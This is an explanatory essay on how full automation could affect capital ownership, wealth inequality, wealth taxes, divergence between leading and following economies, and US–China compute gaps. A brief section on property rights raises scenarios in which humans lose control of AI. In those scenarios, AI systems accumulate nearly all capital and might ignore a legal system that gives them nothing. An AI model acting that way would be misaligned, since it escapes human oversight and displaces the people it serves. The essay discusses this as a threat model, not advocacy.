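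Giving people capital instead of income would automatically link their payments to the economy's growth. But if a household with no savings received $100,000 in shares, needed $10,000 a year from them and could sell them, the shares would run out after about 14 years at a 5 percent return. Growiec and colleagues therefore argue that people should not be able to transfer such shares. A ban on selling would preserve the household's $5,000 annual return but leave it $5,000 a year short of what it needed. The grant has to be large enough as well as protected from sale, just as the Bangladeshi households needed slightly more than a cow to escape poverty.

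Eliminating automation would protect some wages, but in one version of *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, a tax that does so lowers total consumption by 15 percent and the capital stock by 39 percent.

Pension funds already give many workers a share of company profits and let people with small savings invest in a wide range of companies. But workers usually pay into them out of their wages, so they have to build up their holdings before those wages fall. Someone who invests $5,000 a year needs about 22.5 years to reach $200,000 at a 5 percent return, or six years to reach the lower threshold of $50,000 at 20 percent. A worker who loses a job at 40 may also be unable to draw on a pension for another two decades. Trammell and Patel point out that in a fully automated economy, a family that spent its capital could almost never earn it back, and neither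 could its heirs. They suggest that governments might have to limit how quickly people can spend their assets.

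## Whether fortunes keep spreading apart among owners

Households that own enough capital to live on escape the poverty trap, but some of their fortunes may grow faster than others. Trammell and Patel give four conditions under which inequality would stop growing once machines can do all the work. Everyone would have to pay the same tax rate, save the same fraction of their income and earn the same return, and nobody's wealth could suffer sudden shocks. The ratio between any two fortunes would then stay constant.

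Incomes would still be very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest the coefficient might settle at about 0.95, because nearly all income would come from capital and few people own much of it.

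Saving and returns are expected to differ among owners, in which case inequality would not level off. If two people start with equal fortunes and reinvest everything, one at 8 percent a year and the other at 6, the first is about 2.5 times as rich after 50 years. With returns of 30 and 25 percent, the first is about 7 times as rich.

Unequal saving has the same effect. If someone earns 8 percent and spends a quarter of it, their wealth also grows at 6 percent. At a return of 30 percent, someone who saves the whole return would be almost 20 times as rich after 50 years as someone who spends a quarter of it. The rich have usually saved more than the poor, but Trammell and Patel argue that the reason hardly matters, because whoever keeps saving more than others will eventually be among the richest. The gap would widen faster and faster if returns also rose with wealth, as in the equation for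 compute when φ is above 1.

### What luck does to equal owners

Fortunes would spread apart even if everyone saved equally and had the same prospects. Under Gibrat's law, the percentage growth of a fortune doesn't depend on its size, but it varies randomly. Let σ be the standard deviation of the yearly random change in log wealth (not the elasticity of substitution). Independent changes partly cancel, so after t years the standard deviation of log wealth is σ√t. If σ = 0.2, someone whose luck was one standard deviation above average is about 7 times as rich after 25 years as someone whose luck was one standard deviation below. After 100 years, the ratio is about 55.

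Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues (2016), in *The Dynamics of Inequality*, note that this spread grows without bound unless something stabilizes it. They study incomes, but say that their analysis also applies to wealth. One stabilizing force is death. An owner may die and leave a fortune for many heirs to divide, or may simply lose it. Suppose that a fraction δ of fortunes returns to a common starting level each year. Wealth then settles into a Pareto distribution at the top, where the share of people richer than w falls in proportion to w^(−ζ). If the typical fortune neither gains nor loses on the starting level between resets, the exponent is

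ζ = √(2δ)/σ.

A smaller ζ means more wealth at the very top. With σ = 0.2:

| Resets per year | ζ | A fortune ten times as large is rarer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.22 | 17 |
| 2% | 1.00 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.71 | 5 |

When ζ is 1 or less, the distribution has an infinite mean. Average wealth in a real population is always finite, but in this case it never levels off. A run of good luck adds more dollars than an equally long run of bad luck takes away, which at σ = 0.2 raises the average by 2 percent a year, although the typical fortune doesn't grow. The average levels off only if the reset rate is above 2 percent a year. With a reset rate of 1 percent, it keeps growing by 1 percent a year relative to the starting level.

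Trammell and Patel give several reasons to expect fewer resets. AI might make the world more stable, so that wars destroy fewer fortunes. People may live longer. Heirs have often spent their family's wealth, but trusts can already stop them from spending it too quickly, and AI could make such commitments easier to enforce. New entrepreneurs also overtake old fortunes today, but if AI systems start the companies, the owners of those systems would collect the gains. However, rapid technical change could ruin more old fortunes, so the number of resets might not fall.

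Luck alone changes inequality slowly. In the model of Gabaix and colleagues, the distribution moves towards its new shape at the rate δ. If δ is 3 percent a year, the distribution gets halfway there in about 23 years, and the very richest part of it takes longer. They find this far too slow to explain how quickly top American incomes have risen since the 1970s. A faster rise requires some people to have persistently high growth, or growth to increase with income. Luck would therefore be a poor explanation for a rise in wealth inequality within a few years of AI taking over most work.

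### Do richer people earn higher returns?

Norwegian tax records provide some of the best evidence, because Norway taxes wealth and so requires taxpayers to report what they own. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) used 12 years of these records for the whole country. The annual return on wealth was 18 percentage points higher for someone at the 90th percentile of wealth than for someone at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax.

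Much of that gap probably reflects debt at the bottom, where interest payments are large relative to a very small net worth, so it doesn't measure a billionaire's advantage over a millionaire. But among people with positive wealth, average returns still rose steadily with wealth, and more steeply at the very top.

Some people also did better year after year. After accounting for wealth, risk and other measured characteristics, Fagereng and colleagues found lasting differences in returns between individuals, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If two owners started with equal wealth and reinvested everything, one earning 8.8 percent a year would be about ten times as rich after 50 years as one earning the Norwegian average of 3.8 percent. The records are too short to show whether anyone keeps such an advantage that long. Children's returns resembled their parents', but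 less so at the top.

Persistent differences in returns can produce a thick Pareto tail in the distribution of wealth. Fagereng and colleagues describe a 2011 model by Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu in which each person has a fixed rate of return for life and partly passes it on to their children. In that model, differences in returns explain the concentration of wealth at the top better than differences in earnings do.

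*Rich Pickings?* (Bach, Calvet and Sodini, 2020) found that, in Swedish data, expected returns rise with wealth mainly because richer households take more of the risk that affects the whole market. An earlier version put the gap in returns on financial wealth between the top 1 percent and the median household at 4 percent a year. The median household held 21 percent of its wealth in risky assets, compared with 95 percent for the richest 0.01 percent, according to the researchers' figures quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*.

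Smaller savers could buy many of the same risky assets, although they can less easily afford a loss. Cheap stock funds and good advice could therefore close much of a gap caused only by risk. Fagereng and colleagues think risk is not the whole explanation, because returns differed persistently even on insured bank deposits, where risk should play no part. Differences in knowledge may explain that result, and AI advisers could reduce those differences. Trammell and Patel expect everyone with the same budget for advice to get equally good advice. Wealthier people would still have larger budgets, and the same advice would cost them a smaller share of their wealth.

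Who owns the most would then depend partly on how much risk people take. If an investment either doubles or halves each year, with equal chances, someone who puts in everything typically ends up where they started. Someone who keeps half their wealth in it and the rest in cash typically gains about 6 percent a year. That split follows the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel point out that, with equal saving and equal opportunities, people who invest roughly this way end up with almost everything in the long run.

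### Investments that small savers can't buy

Small savers can't get some returns, however much risk they are willing to take. New companies often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, and until then the gains go mostly to founders, early employees and large investors. For example, Anthropic's valuation nearly tripled between March and September 2025, while the company was still private.

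Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19 percent now, according to Trammell and Patel. They connect the rise to the growing importance of software, designs and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. A company may also destroy the value of its secret technology by explaining it to the public. Large investors can send experts to examine the technology privately, so they will pay more for a stake than the public would.

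Extreme inequality could strengthen this trend. If a few people owned nearly all wealth, companies would gain little from selling shares to everyone else. But AI could make technology easier to value and small savings cheaper to pool. Small savers also get some access to private companies through public ones that own stakes in them, as Microsoft does in OpenAI. Trammell and Patel suggest helping small investors pool their money and making it easier for fast-growing firms to go public.

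In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue that AI will favour large pools of capital for another reason. Information is cheap to copy, so its price in a competitive market falls towards zero. AI makes it easier to find valuable ideas in what others publish, but using an idea may require a factory or a large sales network. If a chemist publishes a better battery design, a company that can build a battery plant may earn far more from it than the chemist does. The extreme case they describe is a "capital singularity", in which a few actors, or only one, control nearly all capital and information.

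They offer no measurements. A large company's advantage need not widen the gaps between its owners, because small shareholders who paid the same price as the largest one earn the same percentage return.

### Taxes that slow the largest fortunes

Taxes can change whether fortunes settle into a stable distribution. In the random-growth model, let μ be how much faster the typical existing fortune grows each year than the level at which new owners start. The formula in Gabaix and colleagues becomes

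ζ = (−μ + √(μ² + 2σ²δ))/σ².

A yearly wealth tax lowers μ by about its own rate. Take σ = 0.2, resets of 3 percent a year, and fortunes that gain 2 percent a year on the starting level without a tax:

| Wealth tax | ζ | Share of a rich group's wealth owned by its richest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | no stable value |
| 2% | 1.22 | 66% |
| 4% | 1.82 | 35% |

A flat tax can hold old fortunes down relative to new ones, but it can't stop the gap between two old fortunes from widening. For the owners earning 8 and 6 percent, a 2 percent wealth tax on both would leave the ratio of their fortunes after 50 years at 2.5. A 50 percent tax on their investment income would reduce it to 1.6. To hold the ratio at one, the owner earning 8 percent would have to pay an extra wealth tax of about 1.9 percent a year. Trammell and Patel therefore want taxes that take a larger percentage from larger fortunes.

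They would tax large inheritances especially heavily, because people tend to care more about their own future spending than about what they leave behind. About half of inherited wealth is money that the owner didn't live long enough to spend. They also consider forcing the rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that no one could define "spending" clearly and that the rule would cause enormous waste.

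In their September 2026 survey, Growiec and colleagues compare a wider range of measures and favour giving everyone either a share of capital or an income funded by capital taxes. Taxes on tokens could help at first, but the benefit would fade because, in the survey's framework, physical capital such as chips and robots becomes scarce and AI software's share of income falls towards zero.

Growiec and colleagues assume that inequality within each kind of asset stays constant unless policy changes it. They therefore rank ways to divide a growing capital income, but don't test whether a policy could stop owners' fortunes from spreading apart. An income paid out of capital taxes leaves ownership as it was, while a protected stake for everyone changes it directly. If the public always held a fifth of all capital in equal shares, the most successful private owners could never hold more than four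 fifths between them.

Wossnig's June 2026 simulation does include unequal returns, which differ by about 5 percentage points across its 2,000 households, close to the Norwegian estimate. A household with unusually high returns loses half of that advantage in about eight years, and new households with little wealth replace 2 percent of existing ones each year. Wealth inequality stabilizes without any tax, at a Gini coefficient of 0.63 and with the top 1 percent holding 24 percent of wealth. Widening the spread of returns to 7 points raises the top 1 percent's share to 39 percent. Because high returns fade and new households start with little wealth, the model doesn't include the permanently higher saving that drives Trammell and Patel's spiral.

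A 1 percent wealth tax lowers the Gini coefficient to about 0.19, and a 2 percent tax lowers it to 0.15. A 5 percent tax lowers it only to 0.17 and leaves 7.6 percent of household wealth abroad. In a separate run for a country that owns its AI companies, a 5 percent tax lowers the coefficient only from about 0.60 to about 0.54, so the effect of a given rate depends heavily on the rest of the model. Wossnig calls the larger reductions an upper bound, because the state collects part of the tax as company shares without lowering their price. The state also ends up owning most of the capital, so the outcome depends heavily on who controls the state.

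Owners could move their wealth to avoid the tax. Wossnig assumes that 2 percent of it leaves for each percentage point of tax, based on research into how many of the very rich emigrate. Mowshowitz expects a much stronger reaction to a wealth tax proposed in California, although leaving a state is easier than leaving a country. Full automation would make capital easier to move, because factories without workers could operate almost anywhere and owners could redirect their new investment. Trammell and Patel calculate that such redirection would make the capital in a low-tax country twice that in a high-tax one in around a decade at a 5 percent return, and in less than a year at a 100 percent return. They conclude that countries would have to agree on a common tax, but that a country that refused could grow too large for the others to punish.

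### Would a capital tax hurt workers?

Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax would lower wages while people still work. Savers want a certain return after tax, and they save less if they can't get it. Capital then becomes scarcer, which raises its return before tax until savers are satisfied. With fewer machines to work with, workers produce and earn less. He adds that a tax shrinks the capital stock more when capital can replace labour more easily.

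Suppose capital receives 35 percent of income, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1, and savers insist on the same return after tax. Ignoring depreciation, a 20 percent tax on capital income would eventually reduce the capital stock by 29 percent and wages by 11 percent. Giving workers all the revenue would make up about 84 percent of their combined loss. If the revenue were divided equally among them, those who earn less than about 84 percent of the average wage would still be better off.

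The loss would be smaller if savers were less sensitive to returns. Some very rich people may save most of their income at almost any return, because they already have more than they want to spend. The government could also invest the revenue instead of paying it out, which would replace some of the missing private capital.

Once labour's share of income is close to zero, workers have little left to lose in wages, so the tax's main drawback is slower growth. Trammell and Patel accept this drawback and say it would be larger than today because growth would depend on how much people reinvest. Mowshowitz replies to Albrecht that reducing inequality and raising workers' incomes are different goals. He also thinks a very small tax could support everyone in such a rich economy.

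### Would property rights last?

All these calculations assume that people keep what they own. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds it odd to imagine that AI with such extraordinary abilities would still be under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. He thinks people would more likely lose control of it. If they kept control, he expects abundance to change how they think about property.

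Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but rejects several of them. If AI systems could own property, one that invested better than any person and spent almost nothing on itself would eventually own nearly everything through the same compounding, even if nobody broke the law. Without property rights, AI systems might find it hard to trade and could have reason to ignore a legal system that gave them nothing.

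Growiec and colleagues describe an economy in which independent AI systems accumulate capital alongside people and take a growing share of the total. Inequality among people could fall in that economy, since they would have a smaller share of the capital to divide unequally. But people as a group would be losing their place in the economy, so a falling Gini coefficient would be a misleading sign of success.

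Trammell and Patel say they are exploring what follows if capital drives growth and existing ownership continues. They also think people could keep democratic control without being needed as workers. Redistribution might become easier, because governments would no longer have to reward hard work and because voters see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. People no longer needed for production might also still have power because they could do great damage, for example with engineered viruses. Mowshowitz agrees with Kulveit that such threats would not give people leverage once they had lost both their economic and military importance.

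The two sides agree more about the near future. Mowshowitz expects that voters would tax or confiscate the largest fortunes if inequality became extreme while they still had real control. He would not mind other people owning galaxies if everyone lived well and safely, but he worries that great wealth turns into political power.

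## Competition between a leading and a following economy

Rich countries' economies have usually doubled about every 30 years. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both keep doubling at that pace, the ratio will be the same a century from now. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that AGI could end this stability. If machines can do all the work, a country can turn its output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth could then become superexponential, with a percentage rate that keeps rising, and the larger economy would grow faster than the smaller one.

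Davidson gives each country's output as

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. This is the earlier equation for compute with φ = 2. Take starting outputs of 3 and 2, and set k at 0.01 so that the leader begins by growing at 3 percent a year and the follower at 2:

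| Years | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 69% |
| 30 | 30 | 5 | 6 | 86% |
| 33 | 300 | 5.9 | 51 | 98% |

The leader's advantage can become very large even if output never becomes infinite. A country that is 50 percent larger than another and grows at 3 percent a year is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path and output eventually doubles every two years, the leader will then be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. Davidson thinks output could one day double within weeks, though he notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

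In this simple version, countries neither trade with nor copy each other. Davidson considers four objections, most of which are based on the fact that real countries do both.

### Trade and supply chains

When countries trade freely, each one's growth depends on the output of the whole group, so they grow at similar rates. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If it stopped trading while the other countries kept trading with each other, their bloc would have 75 percent of world output and would grow faster than the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

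Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 percent to 8 percent. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between the two would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States more than 70 percent of the total. The same increase would give China two thirds. The comparison is weak, because Britain's rise took four centuries and left it with less than a tenth of world output.

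An alliance could start with closer to half of world output. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 percent, a majority they would lose if Canada left.

His second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML builds machines that advanced chip factories need, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could replace those machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts output to a third of its previous level everywhere. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and if its output then doubled every year, it would recover in less than two years. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a trade deal that let it keep pulling ahead.

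This reply depends on both sides losing the same proportion of their output. Suppose the leader starts with 60 percent of world output. If its output falls to a third of its earlier level while everyone else's falls to half, the two sides end up the same size and the leader has lost its advantage.

If trade between them were cut off, the United States and China would probably lose different parts of the AI supply chain. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with a wider G7 bloc in eight layers of that chain. China dominates critical raw materials and connected devices, and leads in energy. The G7 bloc dominates semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and digital services, and has a slight edge in communications networks. The paper rates the two sides equal in AI models. China would therefore have to replace foreign chips, and the G7 bloc would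 have to replace Chinese minerals and devices.

### Copying the leader

The third objection, which Davidson finds most convincing, is diffusion. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting methods that already existed. In AI, even OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model gave rivals clues about how to build their own.

Trade would spread the technology further. If American companies had AI that could design excellent robots, they would earn the most by selling its services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. A German manufacturer could then use the AI to build robots in Germany, and those robots could build more. If several AI companies competed for its business, the manufacturer might keep most of the profit.

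The American government could ban such sales, but the country would be poorer in the short run and its AI companies might lose customers to Chinese ones. A ban would also conflict with many Americans' support for free trade and other democracies. Davidson sees two ways a country might impose a ban anyway. A small group could seize power and use obedient AI systems to control the economy. Or the United States and its allies could try to outgrow authoritarian countries, building on their existing export controls on AI chips. China and its allies could do the same if China led.

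As with the lag between AI developers, a fixed delay in copying would leave followers further behind if progress sped up. Suppose the German manufacturer needs a year to copy a new American robot. If robot performance doubles every ten years, the latest model is about 7 percent better than the copy. If it doubles every month, the latest model is about 4,000 times better. But a manufacturer with good AI of its own would need less than a year, so the outcome depends on how much AI the followers have.

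The last objection is that outgrowing the world sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this fear would prevent a bloc from forming. A shared ideology could hold a bloc of countries together, and within one country the government could prevent a breakaway.

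He concludes that a country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of world output, accepted short-term losses and made a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort or whether it would work. He also leaves out military action, which other countries might take long before they became economically irrelevant.

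A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that no one owns yet, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output might claim 90 percent of the energy available in space, and keep that share after other countries had caught up in technology. Claiming resources in proportion to output would preserve its lead without increasing it. The lead would grow only if the first country to reach space could claim a larger share of the resources there than its share of world output.

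Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose it has the only frontier AI, $1 trillion of factories and robots, and nine months before a rival catches up. If the factories and robots can double their own number every month, they will be worth $512 trillion by then, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. If doubling takes a year, as he first estimated for the period just after AGI, they will be worth only about $1.7 trillion. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because AI might improve a lot before the nine months began. He still considers the scenario unlikely.

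### A model with three gaps

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, expresses this dispute in equations. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that feeds its own growth until the follower can no longer restore the balance, which corresponds to a divergent regime.

The model tracks three gaps between a leading and a following economy. The technology gap, x, compares how good their AI and other technology is. The deployment gap, z, compares how widely they use AI, and the hardware gap, h, compares how much AI their machines can run. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

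The leader starts with an outside advantage that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. After that, the technology gap changes at the rate

dx/dt = λx·x + β·z.

The coefficient λx is negative if the follower catches up by copying. If λx is −0.14, copying alone would close half the gap in about five years. A positive λx means better technology helps the leader improve faster, as it might if AI did AI research. The coefficient β measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, for example from the data it collects.

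For the deployment gap, the equation is

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h).

Here ρ measures how strongly better technology increases the use of AI, and λz is negative because the follower adopts AI too. The last term applies only when z is larger than h, which means the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows. τ measures how strongly this shortage holds deployment back. During a shortage, the leader learns only from the AI it can run, so h replaces z in the first equation.

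The third equation describes hardware:

dh/dt = μ·y + λh·h.

The income gap, y, lets the leader build more hardware, and μ measures the strength of this effect. λh is negative because the follower also builds chip factories and data centers.

If investment responds quickly, the gap y equals x + z, or x + h during a hardware shortage. If investment responds slowly, only 70 percent of that gap shows up in income at first, because the leader hasn't yet built the other capital that its new technology needs. With x + z = 1, the leader's income is 2.7 times the follower's under fast investment and initially 2.0 times under slow investment. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the growth of the lead but doesn't prevent it.

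### Two ways for a lead to grow

With plenty of hardware, a lead grows whenever λx is positive. It can also grow when λx is negative, if

βρ > λxλz.

The left side is the strength of what Sytsma calls a development flywheel, a loop in which better technology leads to wider use, which improves the technology further. The right side is the strength of the follower's catch-up.

In the report's flywheel example, λx and λz are both −0.2 and β and ρ are both 0.9, so βρ is 0.81 and λxλz is only 0.04. If the technology and deployment gaps are equal, each grows at 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 a year, doubling about once a year. Because the gaps are logarithms, the ratio between the two economies grows faster than exponentially. A 10 percent lead in income would become a hundredfold lead in about five and a half years.

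Hardware would probably run short long before then. A lead then keeps growing if

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

The loop now works through investment. Higher income pays for more hardware, which lets the leader use more AI, and that use improves the technology. In the flywheel example, μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The lead still grows, but much more slowly.

A second example, which Sytsma calls a stable gap, has weaker loops. All three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plenty of hardware, βρ is 0.08 and λxλz is 0.0225, so this lead would grow too. When hardware is short, βμ is 0.01 and the right side is 0.015, so it shrinks. Solving the equations gives these long-run growth rates for the gaps:

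| Example | Plenty of hardware | Hardware shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.70 a year | 0.15 a year |
| Stable gap | 0.13 a year | −0.02 a year |

At 0.15 a year, the flywheel would take about 25 years to turn a 10 percent lead into a hundredfold one. The "stable" gap also changes, halving about every 32 years, which is slow enough to look stable over the 20 years that Sytsma simulates. Without an outside advantage to sustain it, a gap in these equations almost always either shrinks towards zero or grows without limit.

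The second example is also close to the boundary. If the leader put more of its extra income into hardware, raising μ from 0.05 to 0.065, the gap would grow even during a shortage. If the shortage ended, the gap would double about every five years. A chip shortage can therefore protect the follower, although both economies might want it to end.

### What the simulations assume

No one knows the true values of these coefficients, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Depending on the length of the initial advantage and the speed of investment, the two economies converged in 20 to 24 percent of runs, and the leader had at least a hundred times the follower's income within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent. The remaining runs were technically divergent, but the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's at the end.

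A longer initial advantage made extreme outcomes more common. With fast investment, the leader reached a hundredfold lead in 46 percent of runs after a three-month advantage and 62 percent after a two-year one. The share of runs that converged hardly changed, because an early advantage affects the size of the gap but not whether the gap is self-reinforcing.

Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96 percent of the hundredfold cases. This result reflects the choice of ranges more than what is likely to happen in the future. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62.5 percent of runs. The other λs are always negative but can't cancel a positive λx, so the lead grows in all of those runs by assumption.

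About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, which makes technology self-reinforcing, and 1,942 of them, or 78 percent, reached a hundredfold lead. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, only 82, or about 5 percent, did so, and more than half converged. If the range for λx had ended at 0.10 instead of 0.50, only a quarter of the runs would have had self-reinforcing technology, and the overall shares would have been very different. The shares are therefore not a forecast, though the model can show what follows from each value of λx.

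The upper limit of 0.50 comes from estimates of how much AI could speed up its own research. Sytsma assumes that software progress becomes four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up remains after copying. Under these assumptions, the leader's technology improves about 0.5 log points a year faster than the follower's. But the model multiplies λx by the technology gap, so it matches this estimate only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. At larger gaps, the leader pulls away faster in the model than the estimate implies.

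The ranges for β and ρ, both 0 to 1, are not based on data. If λx and λz are set at −0.15 and −0.225, the midpoints of their negative ranges, about 85 percent of the possible pairs of β and ρ would make a lead grow when hardware is plentiful. Yet only two of the 4,000 runs reached a hundredfold lead through the flywheel alone, because hardware usually ran short first. Another 80 runs reached that lead mainly through reinvestment in hardware.

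A further assumption is that the follower catches up at a constant percentage rate, however far behind it is. Sytsma notes in a footnote that catch-up may strengthen as the gap widens, since there is more to copy. The gap would then settle at a very large but finite level. Suppose the technology gap would grow at 0.1 a year on its own, but stronger copying slows it:

dx/dt = 0.1x − 0.05x².

The gap stops growing at x = 2, where the leader's technology is about 7 times as good as the follower's. If copying strengthened less with distance, at a rate of 0.02 instead of 0.05, the gap would stop growing at x = 5, where the leader's technology is about 150 times as good. How catch-up responds to distance could therefore matter as much as whether technology reinforces itself, but the simulations don't vary this response.

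The model also leaves out trade between the two economies, so it can't be used to test Davidson's first two objections. It assumes that AI does what its operators want and can replace human labour completely. Sytsma shows that a lead can still grow if the replacement is incomplete, though probably on a different timescale.

### Early and late intervention

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader had five times its income. One policy, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its building of data centers. The other, ecosystem containment, limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The simulations started from runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold lead:

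| Strongest version of the policy | Hundredfold lead avoided with self-reinforcing technology | Avoided without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When technology reinforced itself, denial that began earlier, at a smaller gap, prevented about 25 percent of hundredfold leads. Without self-reinforcing technology, the strongest denial policy worked almost as well when it began later, and delay mattered mainly for weaker policies. Sytsma's conclusion that acting early matters more than acting forcefully therefore fits this second group of runs less well, though that group is small, with about 80 runs.

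The policies do poorly against self-reinforcing technology partly because of how they work in the model. Even the strongest denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so if λx starts at 0.30, it falls to 0.24 and the lead keeps growing. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would do better, but Sytsma doesn't show what such a policy would be.

A follower can deny the leader only what the follower controls. Today the leader imposes most of the restrictions, with the United States limiting China's access to chips. China's strongest equivalent would probably be to restrict raw materials, where it is dominant. American controls make it harder for China to catch up in hardware, which in the model means that λh is closer to zero and the lead is more likely to grow.

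### Chinese and American data centers

The hardware gap is easier to observe than the other two because satellites can photograph data centers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (November 2026) compared Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They estimated the Huawei site's power from the cooling equipment on its roofs, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. By their estimate, the operating buildings had the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the compute at Colossus 2.

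The difference in compute between the two sites comes from both power and chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site's computing equipment at 170 megawatts, while Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 946 megawatts and about 1.11 million H100-equivalents for the American site. Colossus 2 has 5.6 times the power and gets about 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt. China's plentiful energy could help narrow the gap in power but not the gap in compute per megawatt.

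Both sites are growing. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.82 million H100-equivalents in early 2027, when Horinger should have about 104,000. Colossus 2 would then have about 17.5 times Horinger's capacity, up from about 14 times, and the gap would have widened from about 1.0 million H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. Horinger's next building should bring it to 141,000 in early 2028.

Comparing the largest sites exaggerates the gap between the United States and China. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese data centers that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, and China can spread its chips over many smaller sites. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting chips, including smuggled ones and foreign chips that Chinese firms rent through the cloud. A rougher estimate, based on the work that Chinese AI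 systems do, is 2.8 million. Epoch AI put the world total at 12 to 16 million at the end of 2025. If these figures are from about the same time, the rest of the world combined has at most five times as much compute as China, so the United States alone must have less than five times as much.

Production of new compute is more unequal than the existing stock. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. If each country relied only on its own leading chip designer, the relative gap would widen every year. But Nvidia sells to much of the world, and Chinese firms can also get chips from other designers or rent them abroad.

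Huawei's main constraint in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies an AI chip with data quickly enough to keep it working. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's compute per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

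China's models are much closer to the frontier than its chips are, but Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese developers up to nine months behind. If effective compute at the frontier doubles every three months, a nine-month lag means an eightfold gap.

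## Whether poorer countries can still catch up

Most countries have no frontier developer and no advanced chip factory, so they are not part of the race between the United States and China. Poorer countries have usually grown by catching up. Many of their workers produce little because they lack good equipment and methods. A poor country can import both from richer countries and raise output quickly, while a rich country has to wait for new inventions. Low wages also help, because a company that moves its sewing machines to a poorer country pays less to run them. Trammell and Patel note that the country also needs suitable schools and institutions, which are harder to import.

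### The record so far

For a long time, most poor countries fell further behind rich ones. Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, cite research finding that the ratio between incomes in the richest and poorest countries grew fivefold from 1870 to 1990. In their own data, incomes diverged by 0.5 percent a year between 1985 and 1995, then converged by 0.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2015. At the 2005–2015 rate, a country with a fifteenth of a rich country's income would grow about 1.9 percentage points a year faster than the rich country, but would need about a century to reach a quarter of its income.

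In *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian find that poorer countries began catching up with richer ones in the mid-1990s, mainly because developing countries grew faster. Of the 43 countries that the World Bank classed as low-income in 1990, 65 percent went on to grow faster than the high-income average, according to an earlier post from the Center for Global Development.

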